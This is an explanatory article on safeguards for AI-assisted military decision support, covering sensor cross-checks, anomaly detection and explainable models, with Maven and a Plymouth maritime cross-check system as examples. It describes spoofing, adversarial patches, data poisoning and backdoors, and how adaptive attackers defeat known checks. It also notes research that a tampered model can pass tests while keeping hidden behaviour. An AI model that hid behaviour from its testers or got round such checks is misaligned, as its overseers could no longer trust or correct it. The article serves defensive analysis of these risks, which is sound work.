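# Sensor cross-checks, anomaly detection and explainable models as safeguards for AI-assisted military decisions

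## How AI-assisted military decision support works and how it goes wrong

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to analyse data and advise a military decision-maker, who formally decides. Armed forces want these systems because they collect far more data than their analysts can review. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The software's outputs range from a box around a vehicle in a video frame to a list of targets with a weapon proposed for each.

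Some of those outputs are wrong because a sensor breaks, a record goes out of date, or an opponent deliberately causes the error. Engineers and officials have proposed three safeguards: checking one source against another, flagging abnormal data automatically, and showing people why the model produced its output. How much a commander can rely on these safeguards depends a good deal on where in the process an error enters.

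### From a drone camera to a commander's screen

Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck on a rural road. The drone records video and a log of its position and the camera's direction at each moment. Software computes the truck's coordinates from that log, so an error in the drone's satellite-navigation fix puts the truck in the wrong place on the map even if the picture is perfect.

A detection model then scans the frames. It is typically a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns from large numbers of labelled images. For each object it outputs a box, a label such as "truck", and a confidence score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 can be read as "right nine times in ten" only if someone has compared the model's scores with how often its labels were right in similar conditions and found that they match.

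Next the software joins the boxes from successive frames into a track, a running estimate of the truck's position and speed. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate or picture. If there is a radar contact nearby, the software must first determine whether it is the same truck. If so, it averages the two positions, giving more weight to the more precise sensor. In the textbook version, each reading gets a weight of 1/σ², where σ is the sensor's typical error. If the camera's typical error is 20 metres and the radar's is 60, the camera's reading gets nine times the weight of the radar's, so two readings 100 metres apart give a fused position 10 metres from the camera's. The formula also gives the result an error of about 19 metres, which is smaller than either sensor's and stays the same whether the readings are ten metres or a kilometre apart. A fused picture can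 therefore look more certain than its sources even when they contradict each other, unless a separate test measures the disagreement.

The truck stops at a compound. The system looks up the location in databases of known sites and units and finds an entry for an enemy supply depot. The system now links the truck to military activity because of that entry. The video would not show whether the entry was eight years old.

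A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may then turn the track history, the site entry and any intercepted messages into a paragraph. According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described language models that take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. An official at US Transportation Command described a simpler tool that uses aircraft and cargo data to give the commander a summary of the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds. The official said this used to take four or five people hours. *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, a Vanguard USA article relaying a DefenseScoop interview, notes that nobody has independently verified the time savings.

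The last step in the chain is a recommendation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the Pentagon's platform outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, while a separate tool proposes which aircraft or munition to assign to each target. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and can order the strike from the same interface.

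The chain contains four different jobs, all often called "the AI", and some are easier to test than others. Engineers can test an image classifier on pictures with known contents, and a fusion program on a vehicle whose position they know. They can check a written summary against its source reports, sentence by sentence. But they have no correct ranking against which to test a program that ranks targets, because which target is "most important" is a judgement. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by critics of military AI, illustrates how much a ranking can hide. In it, an army scores each resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force, and treats anyone who scores seven or above as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence behind a score of seven.

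Ranking also mixes predictions about fuel and flight time, which follow physical laws, with predictions about what an enemy will do next. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in its review of these systems that accurate models and directly observed data are lacking for this kind of human behaviour. Batir, by contrast, named interpreting an adversary's intent as one of the things language models can help analysts with. The two positions are compatible only if the analyst treats the model's interpretation of intent as a suggestion.

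### The Maven Smart System and its scale

The Maven Smart System brings most of this chain into one interface. The software company Palantir builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. Press reports often confuse the system with Maven's recognition models, which find objects in imagery. The system is the platform that takes in those detections along with many other feeds.

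The most quoted figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says that more than 179 data feeds flow into the system and that the number of targets it could process rose from around 1,000 a day to 5,000 once language models were added. Both figures hold up, with qualifications. The 179 feeds are from US Central Command's (the headquarters for the Middle East) deployment in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The rise to 5,000 matches a fivefold gain in targeting speed that Manson's book attributes to a single unnamed official, so the two are probably the same claim.

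It is also a figure for capacity, not actual strikes. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That averages about 340 a day, though they hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Manson cautioned in an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the first-day total was not necessarily due to AI. Another official has spoken of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Recommendations, targets processed and targets struck are different things, and none of these accounts defines its terms precisely enough for the numbers to be compared.

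Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. In a March letter, described in the Reuters report *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026), deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, which gives it a stable line in the defence budget. On 22 September Harper still described this as an instruction, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The Marine Corps has opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon from 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

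The language model inside the system has changed too. It was Anthropic's Claude until the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October 2026 that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, plus models with published parameters such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). These are a contractor's claims about its own product. If they are correct, the 5,000-a-day figure describes a configuration that no longer exists, and anyone who had measured how often Claude's output contained fabricated information would have to repeat the measurement for the new models.

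Sources disagree about how these volumes affect checking. CSIS says the platform can speed up targeting decisions without losing analytical rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing, and it gives no error rates. In exercises, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Manson argues that the ability to verify is eroding. She describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each item. This is one man's experience, but it clearly illustrates automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

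Sankar's own numbers partly support her. He told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That works out at about 14 seconds per strike, though other people may review the same strikes at other stages. Palantir's position, as Newsmax relayed it, is that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. Nobody seriously disputes that formal arrangement, but it is harder to establish what the person approving can find out in the time available.

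### Faults and manipulation

A fault is an error nobody intended. Four kinds matter for the truck and its compound:

- Sensor fault: the drone's camera mount slips by two degrees, and every vehicle it films appears a few hundred metres from its true position.
- Stale record: a database still lists a site as military after a school has opened there, as officials say happened at Minab in Iran, where an analyst's correction sat in a system with no link to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.
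- Conditions unlike the training data: a model that learned from desert footage labels snow-covered tractors as armoured vehicles.
- Invented statement: a language model's summary cites an intercepted call about a rocket delivery, and the files contain no such call.

Manipulation is an error that an opponent caused on purpose. It too has four main forms:

- Spoofing means sending a sensor or receiver a false signal that looks genuine: a false navigation signal shifts the drone's computed position, and the truck's with it.
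- An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misreads it: a missile launcher carries a printed pattern, or adversarial patch, and the model labels it a bus.
- Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from or looks up: an opponent floods local channels with false reports of a convoy, and the summary later cites them as evidence.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present: a recognition model passes every acceptance test and then ignores any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof.

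A sensor fault and a deliberate manipulation can look identical on the screen. A truck may appear in the wrong place because a camera mount slipped or because someone spoofed the drone. The difference matters for safeguards because an opponent who knows the checks, unlike a slipped mount, can choose an error that passes them. This is called an adaptive attack. Even if a check has caught every broken sensor for ten years, that record shows little about how well it would work against an enemy.

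Errors also become harder to notice as they pass from one stage to the next, because each stage uses the previous stage's output and much of the uncertainty is lost. An object labeled "truck" with a score of 0.6 may appear in the commander's summary as "a truck", without the score. Language models make this worse because, as CSET warns, they can present incorrect information confidently, fabricate justifications for it, and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

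### Where the three safeguards fit

A cross-check, also called multi-sensor validation, tests whether a second source shows what it should if the first is right. If the camera tracks a truck moving along the road at 60 kilometres an hour, a ground radar that covers the road should show something moving at that speed. Cross-checks fit naturally at the fusion stage and at the database stage, where a recent satellite image can be compared with an old entry. Maven already lets people cross-check by hand, by switching between sensor types on one map.

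Anomaly detection automatically flags data that differ from what is normal or predicted. It can be applied at almost any point, from raw sensor readings to finished tracks. As a safeguard, it gives people a reason to distrust the data, for example when a track shows a truck covering three kilometres in one second. Militaries can also use the technique to find places to examine more closely. In Airwars' story, algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites, which become potential targets.

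An explanation method presents reasons, influential inputs or evidence for a model's output. For the detection model, it might produce a heat map of the pixels that raised the score for "truck". For the summary, it might link each sentence to a report and show the report's provenance, the record of where the information came from and how it was processed. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the output, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

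In principle, each safeguard could reveal the following errors.

| Error | Cross-check | Anomaly detection | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Yes, if a second sensor covers the same spot | Yes for a sudden jump, less so for slow drift | Rarely |
| Stale record | Yes, against recent imagery | Rarely: an old entry looks like any other | Yes, if it gives the entry's date and origin |
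| Conditions unlike the training data | Yes, if the other sensor still works in them | Yes | Sometimes, if it highlights the background and not the vehicle |
| Invented statement | Yes, against the original reports | Rarely: fluent text looks normal | Yes, if each sentence links to a source |
| Spoofing | Yes, if the false signal reaches only one sensor | Sometimes, if the signal breaks an expected pattern | Rarely |
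| Adversarial example | Yes, with a different kind of sensor | Sometimes | Sometimes, if it highlights the patch |
| Data poisoning | Yes, with a source the opponent has not reached | Sometimes, when screening data before use | Sometimes, if it traces the output to the planted item |
| Backdoor | Yes, with a model of different origin | Rarely before the trigger appears | Rarely before the trigger appears |

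The cross-check column looks the strongest, but every "yes" in it is conditional, nearly always on the second source not sharing the first one's error. For example, two cameras on the same drone share its navigation fix, and two databases may copy the same old entry.

According to Clubic, Palantir says it has added AI agents to check one step of the targeting process that it does not itself manage, but gives no figures on what they catch.

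### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well such a check performs. The detection rate is the share of bad inputs or outputs that the check flags. The false alarm rate is the share of good ones that it flags. Suppose that testers feed a check 100 bad outputs and 100 good ones, and count what happens:

| | Output is bad | Output is good |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags it | 90 caught | 5 false alarms |
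| Check lets it pass | 10 missed | 95 rightly passed |

Calculated within its own column, the detection rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false alarm rate is 5 out of 100, or 5%. The two rates need to be read together, because a check that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% but is useless. Operators can adjust the threshold on most checks, and a stricter setting usually raises both rates.

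People often confuse these two numbers with a third, the share of all alarms that are false. This share is calculated from the top row of the table and depends heavily on how rare bad outputs are in practice. The same confusion arises with recognition models. A Lawfare review of Manson's book notes that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect, although during one live raid an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. That figure is a share of the model's detections. It doesn't measure how many people and vehicles the model missed, or how many empty patches of ground it correctly left unmarked.

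## Four views of how far these safeguards can be trusted

Nearly everyone who writes about these safeguards accepts that they catch some errors, but they disagree about which errors get through and what armed forces should do about it. Engineers who build cross-checks argue that an opponent can rarely fool several different sensors at once. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning answer that a check that has worked well against accidents may fail against someone who has studied it. Policy analysts tend to see the people and organisations around the machine as the weak point. Some philosophers and military educators hold that explanations help engineers far more than they help soldiers. A writer can hold two of these views at once, because they do not all answer the same question.

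### Fooling several sensors at once

*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) begins with how a ship's crew gathers information. Officers look out of the window, watch the radar, listen to the radio and read the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the unauthenticated broadcasts in which ships report their identity, position and size. A model that receives only camera images has a fraction of this information, and an opponent needs to corrupt only those images to mislead it.

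Suppose an opponent broadcasts the AIS identity of an oil tanker that isn't there. The radar shows nothing at the reported position, so the system lowers its confidence in the contact. The opponent might place a buoy there to give the radar something to detect. But AIS messages include a ship's length and width, and a buoy returns a much smaller echo than a tanker. Every added comparison forces the opponent to make one more false signal agree with the others.

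The Plymouth researchers claim two further advantages over the usual defences. First, a cross-check compares claims about the world, so it does not need to identify the trick that produced a false one. It can work against a printed patch or a false broadcast, and the researchers infer, but have not tested, that it can also work against a backdoor. Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to a model's training data, mostly protects against attacks resembling those examples and can make the model somewhat less accurate on real objects. Second, the cross-check runs after the model has produced its output, so it can still help when the model has been fooled. The researchers aim to make attacks not worth carrying out, and do not promise an unhackable system. In their trials the system rejected many false contacts outright, although a coordinated deception got past a basic version of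 it.

Simple arithmetic supports this view. If an opponent has a one-in-ten chance of fooling each of three sensors, and the attempts are independent, the chance of fooling all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If a single trick works on all three, the chance stays at one in ten. Shaza Arif, writing in the Australian defence journal The Forge in December 2025, therefore asks militaries to rely on sources that are independent and different in kind, so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system.

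On land, *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026), from the European research project SINTRA, applies the same reasoning to civil ports, airports and fences. SINTRA's system at the Port of Kemi combines microphones, vibration and proximity sensors, and two cameras that view the same fence line from different angles. An intruder wearing a pattern that fools one camera's model would still have to fool the second camera, stay silent and avoid shaking the fence. The video software also raises an alarm only when an event persists over many frames, so an attack that works on a single frame has no effect.

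The project also compares physical movements with digital records. If a truck leaves a sector of the harbour and the log contains no authorisation, the system alerts the guards. SINTRA presents this as a defence against insiders who tamper with the log, but it seems weaker than claimed against an insider who forges the authorisation. The record would then match the movement, and the system would raise no alert unless the forger got some detail wrong.

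The economic argument is strongest against thieves and smugglers, who give up when the effort exceeds the value of the cargo. It applies less well to war. Walter and colleagues assume that false radar signals are hard to produce, and that an opponent gains little practical benefit from putting a real object of the right size in place of the imaginary ship. A navy trying to protect a fleet may decide that such deception is worth the effort.

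### An opponent who has studied the check

The philosopher David Danks, then at Carnegie Mellon University, described the military version of this worry in IEEE Spectrum. A few pieces of tape can steer a self-driving car into the wrong lane, but only if somebody places them carefully. Civilian operators can reasonably assume that nobody will bother, but armed forces can't, because they want to send machines where it is too dangerous to send people. In those places the enemy has the most control over the surroundings, and has the time and means to prepare.

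A check can catch nearly all accidental errors and still miss every deliberate attack. If errors come in 100 equally common kinds and a check catches 99 of them, it will detect 99% of accidental errors. But an opponent who finds the remaining kind can use it every time, and the detection rate against that opponent is zero.

Engineers found that compressing an image could remove the tiny alterations attackers use to mislead a model. Other researchers then produced alterations that survive compression, as Walter and colleagues acknowledge. Attack researchers have broken many published anomaly detectors in the same way, by designing attacks around them. They regard a defence as untested until someone who knows how it works has seriously tried to defeat it.

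By that standard, the Plymouth results establish less than they seem to. In the image experiments, the researchers optimised their attacks against the detection models but not against the final confidence score, which includes the cross-checks. They did search their own system for weaknesses, and they added the size comparison partly to deal with coordinated deception. It is still unknown how the improved system would perform against an attacker who had read the paper.

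Danks's remedy is to keep people involved, because they can often recognise an attack that has fooled the machine. No intelligence officer would mistake a turtle for a rifle, as one attacked image classifier did. But intelligence and surveillance produce too much data for people to watch it all. Requiring the system to show its evidence is only a partial solution, because some systems process data on the sensor itself and may discard the original image. Even if the system keeps the evidence, there may be no time to look at it in a real crisis. Danks also thinks that insisting on explainable models may limit performance, though he qualifies this with "arguably".

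Even on this view, there are two reasons not to dismiss the safeguards entirely. Laboratory attackers often have complete access to the model, and an enemy may not. Some defences also come with a mathematical guarantee. SINTRA uses a method called MMCert, which proves that a classification will stay the same as long as an attacker, however skilled, changes the inputs by less than a set amount. The proof does not cover larger changes, which an enemy could still make.

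### The person who has to approve

Even a check that works perfectly has to influence somebody's decision. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways argue that this step is the problem. They imagine software that merges intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. When one target prepares to move, an analyst asks for strike options that use only the forces already nearby. The software suggests a weapon with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of losing the target against the added risk to civilians.

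All three exercise judgement, but the ranking has already determined which target they discuss, and the software has drawn up the options. They would struggle to verify the estimate independently in the time they have. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect automation bias to be worst when a system combines several analytical steps into a single recommendation, because the user has no intermediate result to question. They also expect confirmation bias, since people examine an output less closely when it matches what they already believed. Over months, analysts who keep deferring to the software may lose the skill to do the assessment without it.

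In *From Reliability to Fit*, C. Anthony Pfaff (2026) of the US Army War College draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues to argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because users who rarely see it fail stop checking it. The same could happen with the safeguards. In the Plymouth system, the box around a contact turns green when the sensors agree. A user who has seen five hundred correct green boxes has little reason to examine the next one, and a skilled opponent would want to exploit that trust by causing a false green box.

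The human-rights campaigners Article 36 and Human Rights Watch reach a similar view through the debate on autonomous weapons, where they have pressed for "meaningful human control". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that putting a person in the decision chain does not guarantee that control. The person may not understand the system, may be too slow to step in, or may defer to the machine out of habit.

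Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle, with a specific person accountable for each engagement. If each review took ten minutes, reviewing 1,000 targets at one stage would take about 167 hours, or 21 people each working an eight-hour shift. Adding them would double the roughly 20-person targeting cell in the exercises that CSET described. A large military could supply the extra people, so the shortage of time is partly the result of staffing decisions that commanders could change. Arif notes that human review gives up some of the speed that makes the software worth having.

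This view rests on less measurement than its confident tone suggests. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that the technical failures they list have occurred in experiments and could plausibly occur in operations. They give no figures for how often officers approve a bad recommendation, or how often officers would have made the same mistake unaided.

### Explanations for the engineer, familiarity for the user

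Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, presents the fullest challenge to the third safeguard, explainable models. He first narrows the problem to opaque systems that could mistake a civilian for a combatant. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar emissions, for example, follows fixed rules, and the soldier who launches it needs to know when it will work, not how to program it. Other systems use opaque AI, but for tasks where targeting mistakes are unlikely. His example is the US research agency DARPA's software for dogfights between jets.

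Wood observes that when such a system operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. Reading them in advance does not help much either, because nobody knows exactly what the system will encounter, from what angle or in what light. A list of every factor that might matter would be too long to use, and a shorter list would omit the one that turned out to matter.

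Where a person does supervise, the explanation can fail by giving too little detail or too much. Wood illustrates the first problem with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which one heat map shows which parts of a photograph of a dog count as evidence for "Siberian husky" and another shows which parts count as evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look very similar, so a user who saw only the one for the label the model chose might find it reassuring and learn almost nothing. A fuller explanation could expose the problem, but it would take time to read and might require a computer scientist's training.

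He also worries that explainable models could lead officers to believe that anyone trained on one such system can operate another, or to treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a system acceptable to deploy. Either belief would weaken the case for long, specific training, which he thinks provides most of the protection.

Wood's model for that training is a soldier with a combat dog. The handler cannot read the dog's mind, but predicts its behaviour better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. For example, Wood's pet dog Buddy has six distinguishable ways of sniffing. One is faster and more frantic, and means he knows food is nearby and is trying to find it. Wood could describe this sniff to a stranger in writing, but the stranger would not know what it was faster than. Wood wants AI systems to have similar dedicated handlers, preferably people who trained alongside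 the system from the start. He recommends giving engineers and troubleshooters as much explanation as possible.

His later work with Andrew Rebera puts even more emphasis on the person. Wood and Rebera describe recognition software that flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard reviews the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. The guard never learns why the software made its mistake and does not need to. This is a cross-check by eye, and it works only because the guard has the original footage and the time to watch it.

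Wood writes mostly about autonomous weapons, so the argument may not fully apply to decision support systems. These always have a human reader, and their explanations can cover the evidence as well as the model. Wood's objections apply fully to a heat map, because it explains only the model. But an analyst who follows a link from a target nomination to the eight-year-old database entry behind it learns something about the target, and can see the problem without being a computer scientist.

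The dog analogy also assumes that the dog stays the same. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model every few months or weeks, replacing each version before anyone has fully reviewed it. Palantir says Maven's language models have already changed. Few of the platform's roughly 100,000 users can be handlers in Wood's sense. Testing, which this camp also recommends, is not enough on its own either. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that a tampered model can behave normally in tests and keep its hidden behaviour through standard safety measures, including testers' deliberate attempts to provoke that behaviour.

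Pfaff agrees with Wood that a military should judge the whole human-machine team, but for a different reason. Engineers can, at least in principle, check whether a model identified an enemy vehicle correctly and retrain it if it didn't. But a plan's outcome doesn't show whether the plan was sound, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a false correlation. Pfaff would therefore have staffs ask over repeated decision cycles whether the team notices what matters, produces plausible explanations and corrects itself. This suits planning well, but it needs repetition, and a staff deciding whether to bomb a particular building has no second cycle to learn from.

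Others want AI systems to give their users more explanation, and sooner. Jeff Druce of Charles River Analytics, who works on making AI systems explainable, told the electronic-warfare journal JED (2025) that military AI can produce complex courses of action almost instantly while users cannot see the reasoning behind them. *Targeting in the Black Box*, published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, makes the legal case. Under the law of armed conflict, whether an action was legal often depends on whether the explanation offered for it is true, and a state that cannot find out why its software nominated a building as a target will struggle to give a true explanation.

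Much of this disagreement disappears once it is clear who the explanation is for. Wood accepts that explanations are valuable before deployment and after a mistake, which meets the engineer's needs and many of the investigator's. The remaining dispute is about the few minutes before a strike, when a commander must be able to justify the decision but has very little time to read.

### What governments and NATO require

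Official texts mostly require people to understand AI systems but don't specify how well. In February 2020 the US defence department adopted five ethical principles for AI. The "traceable" principle requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation be open to audit. NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 includes a similar principle, "explainability and traceability", which the allies kept in their 2024 revision. Britain's defence policy of 2022 likewise requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. JSP 936, the defence ministry's rulebook of November 2024, gives project teams procedures for applying such principles.

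US Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, has more force but a narrower scope, governing autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Wood lists it, along with a 2021 paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, among the texts that treat explainability as a factor in responsible use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways treat the directive as the policy in force and want the Pentagon to extend it. They stress that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. Nearly the whole chain from the drone's camera to the commander's screen therefore falls outside the main American rules on autonomy.

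The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritizes speed. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned models, and it calls for the newest commercial models to be available to users within 30 days of their public release. This deadline is a measurable standard, but only for delivery. It also directly conflicts with Wood's advice, because handlers cannot get to know a system that changes so often. It is unclear how much the 2020 principles still matter in practice alongside the strategy, although Directive 3000.09 refers to them.

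None of these texts sets a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a test of faithfulness that a safeguard must meet. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, an academic study of transparency in military AI, also finds no clear guidelines on how much a commander must understand. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025) aims to narrow the gap between abstract principles and practical guidance. The US Congress has taken a first step by requiring a Pentagon team, under the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing before the framework is ready.

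Under the law, according to the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black*, the state must determine whether the systems it acquires are legally and ethically acceptable, and commanders may rely on that determination. The missing threshold matters because a commander who trusts a green box is also trusting that someone earlier in the process measured how often green boxes are wrong.

### Five questions of fact

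Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much speed a military should give up to spare civilians. The rest is about five questions that evidence could answer.

1. How often do separate sources go wrong together? The case for layered checks rests on multiplying small probabilities, which is legitimate only if the errors are independent. If sources often share a navigation signal, a database or a supplier, the one-in-a-thousand chance drifts back towards one in ten.

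2. Do the checks survive an opponent who knows them? Only tests in which the attacker aims at the check itself can tell. If detection rates hold up under such attacks, the engineers are right to speak of raising the cost. If the rates collapse, the attack researchers are right.

3. Do explanations reflect what determined the output? Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to be able to require "faithful and human-readable reasoning traces" from suppliers, which presupposes that suppliers can provide them and buyers can recognise them. An unfaithful explanation could mislead Wood's engineers as badly as it misleads a soldier.

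4. Do operators make better decisions when they have these aids? The title of *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives an idea of how seldom researchers have tested this for explanations. The labels that vision software puts on objects are not much better supported: a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre finds little empirical evidence for the assumption that they reduce error on the battlefield. Wood's alternative needs the same test, with experienced handlers compared against newcomers who have good explanations.

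5. Is there time to act on a warning? An alarm is useful only if someone can investigate it and stop the strike before the weapon is released. That depends on how many alarms arrive, how many of them are false, how many people are on shift, and whether the officer who calls a halt can expect the commander's support.

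## How one sensor is checked against another, and what sea trials found

Suppose an uncrewed boat receives an AIS message from a 250-metre tanker four kilometres to the east. To cross-check the message, software has to work out what the boat's radar and camera should show and compare that with their actual readings.

Walter and colleagues tested one such system, which they call Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), on *Bauza*, an uncrewed research vessel that the University of Plymouth usually runs from a remote control room. The project has some defence background, since *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) used data from the same university fleet, with funding from the Alan Turing Institute's Defence and Security programme.

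The software works on images recorded from the radar screen, the AIS display and a 4K camera. Three small neural networks, one per source, draw boxes around the contacts they find and give each a confidence score before any cross-checking begins.

### The steps of a cross-check

The first step is to align the reports in time. Ships send AIS messages at intervals of two seconds to three minutes, depending on their class and speed (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, 2026). A tanker at 12 knots covers about 185 metres in 30 seconds, so software has to move an old AIS position forward along the ship's course before comparing it with a fresh radar echo. Small timing errors can greatly reduce detection accuracy. In an attack on road-vehicle sensors described in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), delaying the laser scanner's data by one frame cut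 a standard measure of 3D detection accuracy by 88.5%.

Positions need aligning too. AIS gives a latitude and longitude, while radar gives a distance and a bearing from the boat, so the software needs the boat's position and heading to put both on one map. Camera pictures are harder to align because they contain no distances. DFCR uses a homography, a 3×3 grid of numbers that converts points on a flat surface into points in a picture of that surface. The software writes a map position as (x, y, 1), multiplies it by the grid, and divides the first two numbers of the result by the third to get the pixel's coordinates. Engineers can calculate the grid from four landmarks whose positions they know on both the map and the picture, provided no three lie in a line.

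This works well close to the boat and badly near the horizon. With a 4K camera three metres above the water and a 60-degree field of view, two boats in the same direction, one and two kilometres away, would appear only about five pixels apart. A wave that tilted the camera by one degree would shift both by about 64 pixels. Walter and colleagues allow for such errors by placing a bell-shaped probability distribution around each contact, so that a near miss still counts towards a match.

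The software must then decide which AIS report belongs to which radar echo. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, set out a fuller procedure than the Plymouth paper does, for a system meant to help vessels avoid collisions. For every possible pair, it calculates a distance that takes account of how accurate each measurement usually is:

D = √[(Δnorth/σ₁)² + (Δeast/σ₂)² + (Δspeed/σ₃)² + (Δcourse/σ₄)²]

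Each Δ is the difference between the AIS report and the radar contact, and each σ is the typical size of that difference for a genuine match. Suppose the two differ by 100 metres north, 100 metres east, one knot of speed and 10 degrees of course, and the typical differences are 100 metres in each direction, half a knot and 10 degrees. D is then √(1 + 1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.6. If the software accepts values up to 3, this pair remains a candidate.

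NavEYE then chooses the set of one-to-one pairs with the smallest total distance. Suppose the tanker's AIS report lies 1.0 from echo A and 1.2 from echo B, while a ferry's report lies 1.1 from echo A and 5 from echo B. Software that matched the closest pair first would give echo A to the tanker. The ferry would have no acceptable echo left, and its genuine report would look fake. Minimising the total gives echo B to the tanker and echo A to the ferry. Liu and colleagues also warn that a homography alone becomes ambiguous in dense traffic, so they match camera contacts by both bearing and distance.

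DFCR next predicts whether a second sensor should also detect the object. A tanker within radar range should produce a large echo if no land is in the way, but a kayak may produce none, and radar cannot detect a ship behind a headland. DFCR therefore counts a missing match against a contact only where one should exist.

DFCR makes three comparisons. Multisensor validation checks whether another source has a matching contact of the same kind, position validation checks whether the contact is where it should be, and metadata validation compares the ship's reported length and width with the size of its radar echo.

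The size check uses a support vector machine, a program that learns a line dividing two groups of examples, in this case plausible and suspicious pairs of AIS and radar contacts. Training selects the line that leaves the widest gap between the groups, with a penalty for each example on the wrong side or too close to the line. In a simple version, the program would calculate w₁ × (AIS length) + w₂ × (echo length) + b and pass the pair if the answer is positive. With made-up values of −1, 1 and 50, a 250-metre tanker with a 230-metre echo gives 30 and passes. If the same AIS length is paired with the echo of a five-metre buoy, the answer is −195 and the pair fails. A genuine tanker would also fail if its crew had accidentally entered the wrong length in its AIS set and the error was large enough. The paper gives no separate error rate for this check.

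Having several sensors protects a system much less if it merges their data without explicit comparisons like these. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a fused system for road vehicles remained highly sensitive to attacks on its camera, although the radar attacks in the tests had little effect. The paper recommends estimating each sensor's reliability separately and checking the sensors against each other.

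### From three comparisons to one score

DFCR turns the comparisons into a new confidence score. It starts with the detection model's own score, adds a fixed amount for each check the contact passes, and subtracts the same amount for each check it fails. The result has to stay between 0 and 1.

If a contact starts with a score of 0.75 and each check has a step of 0.3, failing all three checks lowers the score to 0.45, then 0.15, then −0.15, which the software raises to 0.

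Now suppose it passes the first two checks and fails the third. The paper states the rule in two ways, which give different scores. The step-by-step algorithm applies the limits after every check, so the score rises to 1.05 and is cut to 1, stays at 1 after the second check, and ends at 0.7. The summary formula adds everything up before applying the limits, so the total is 0.75 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1.05, which is cut to 1.

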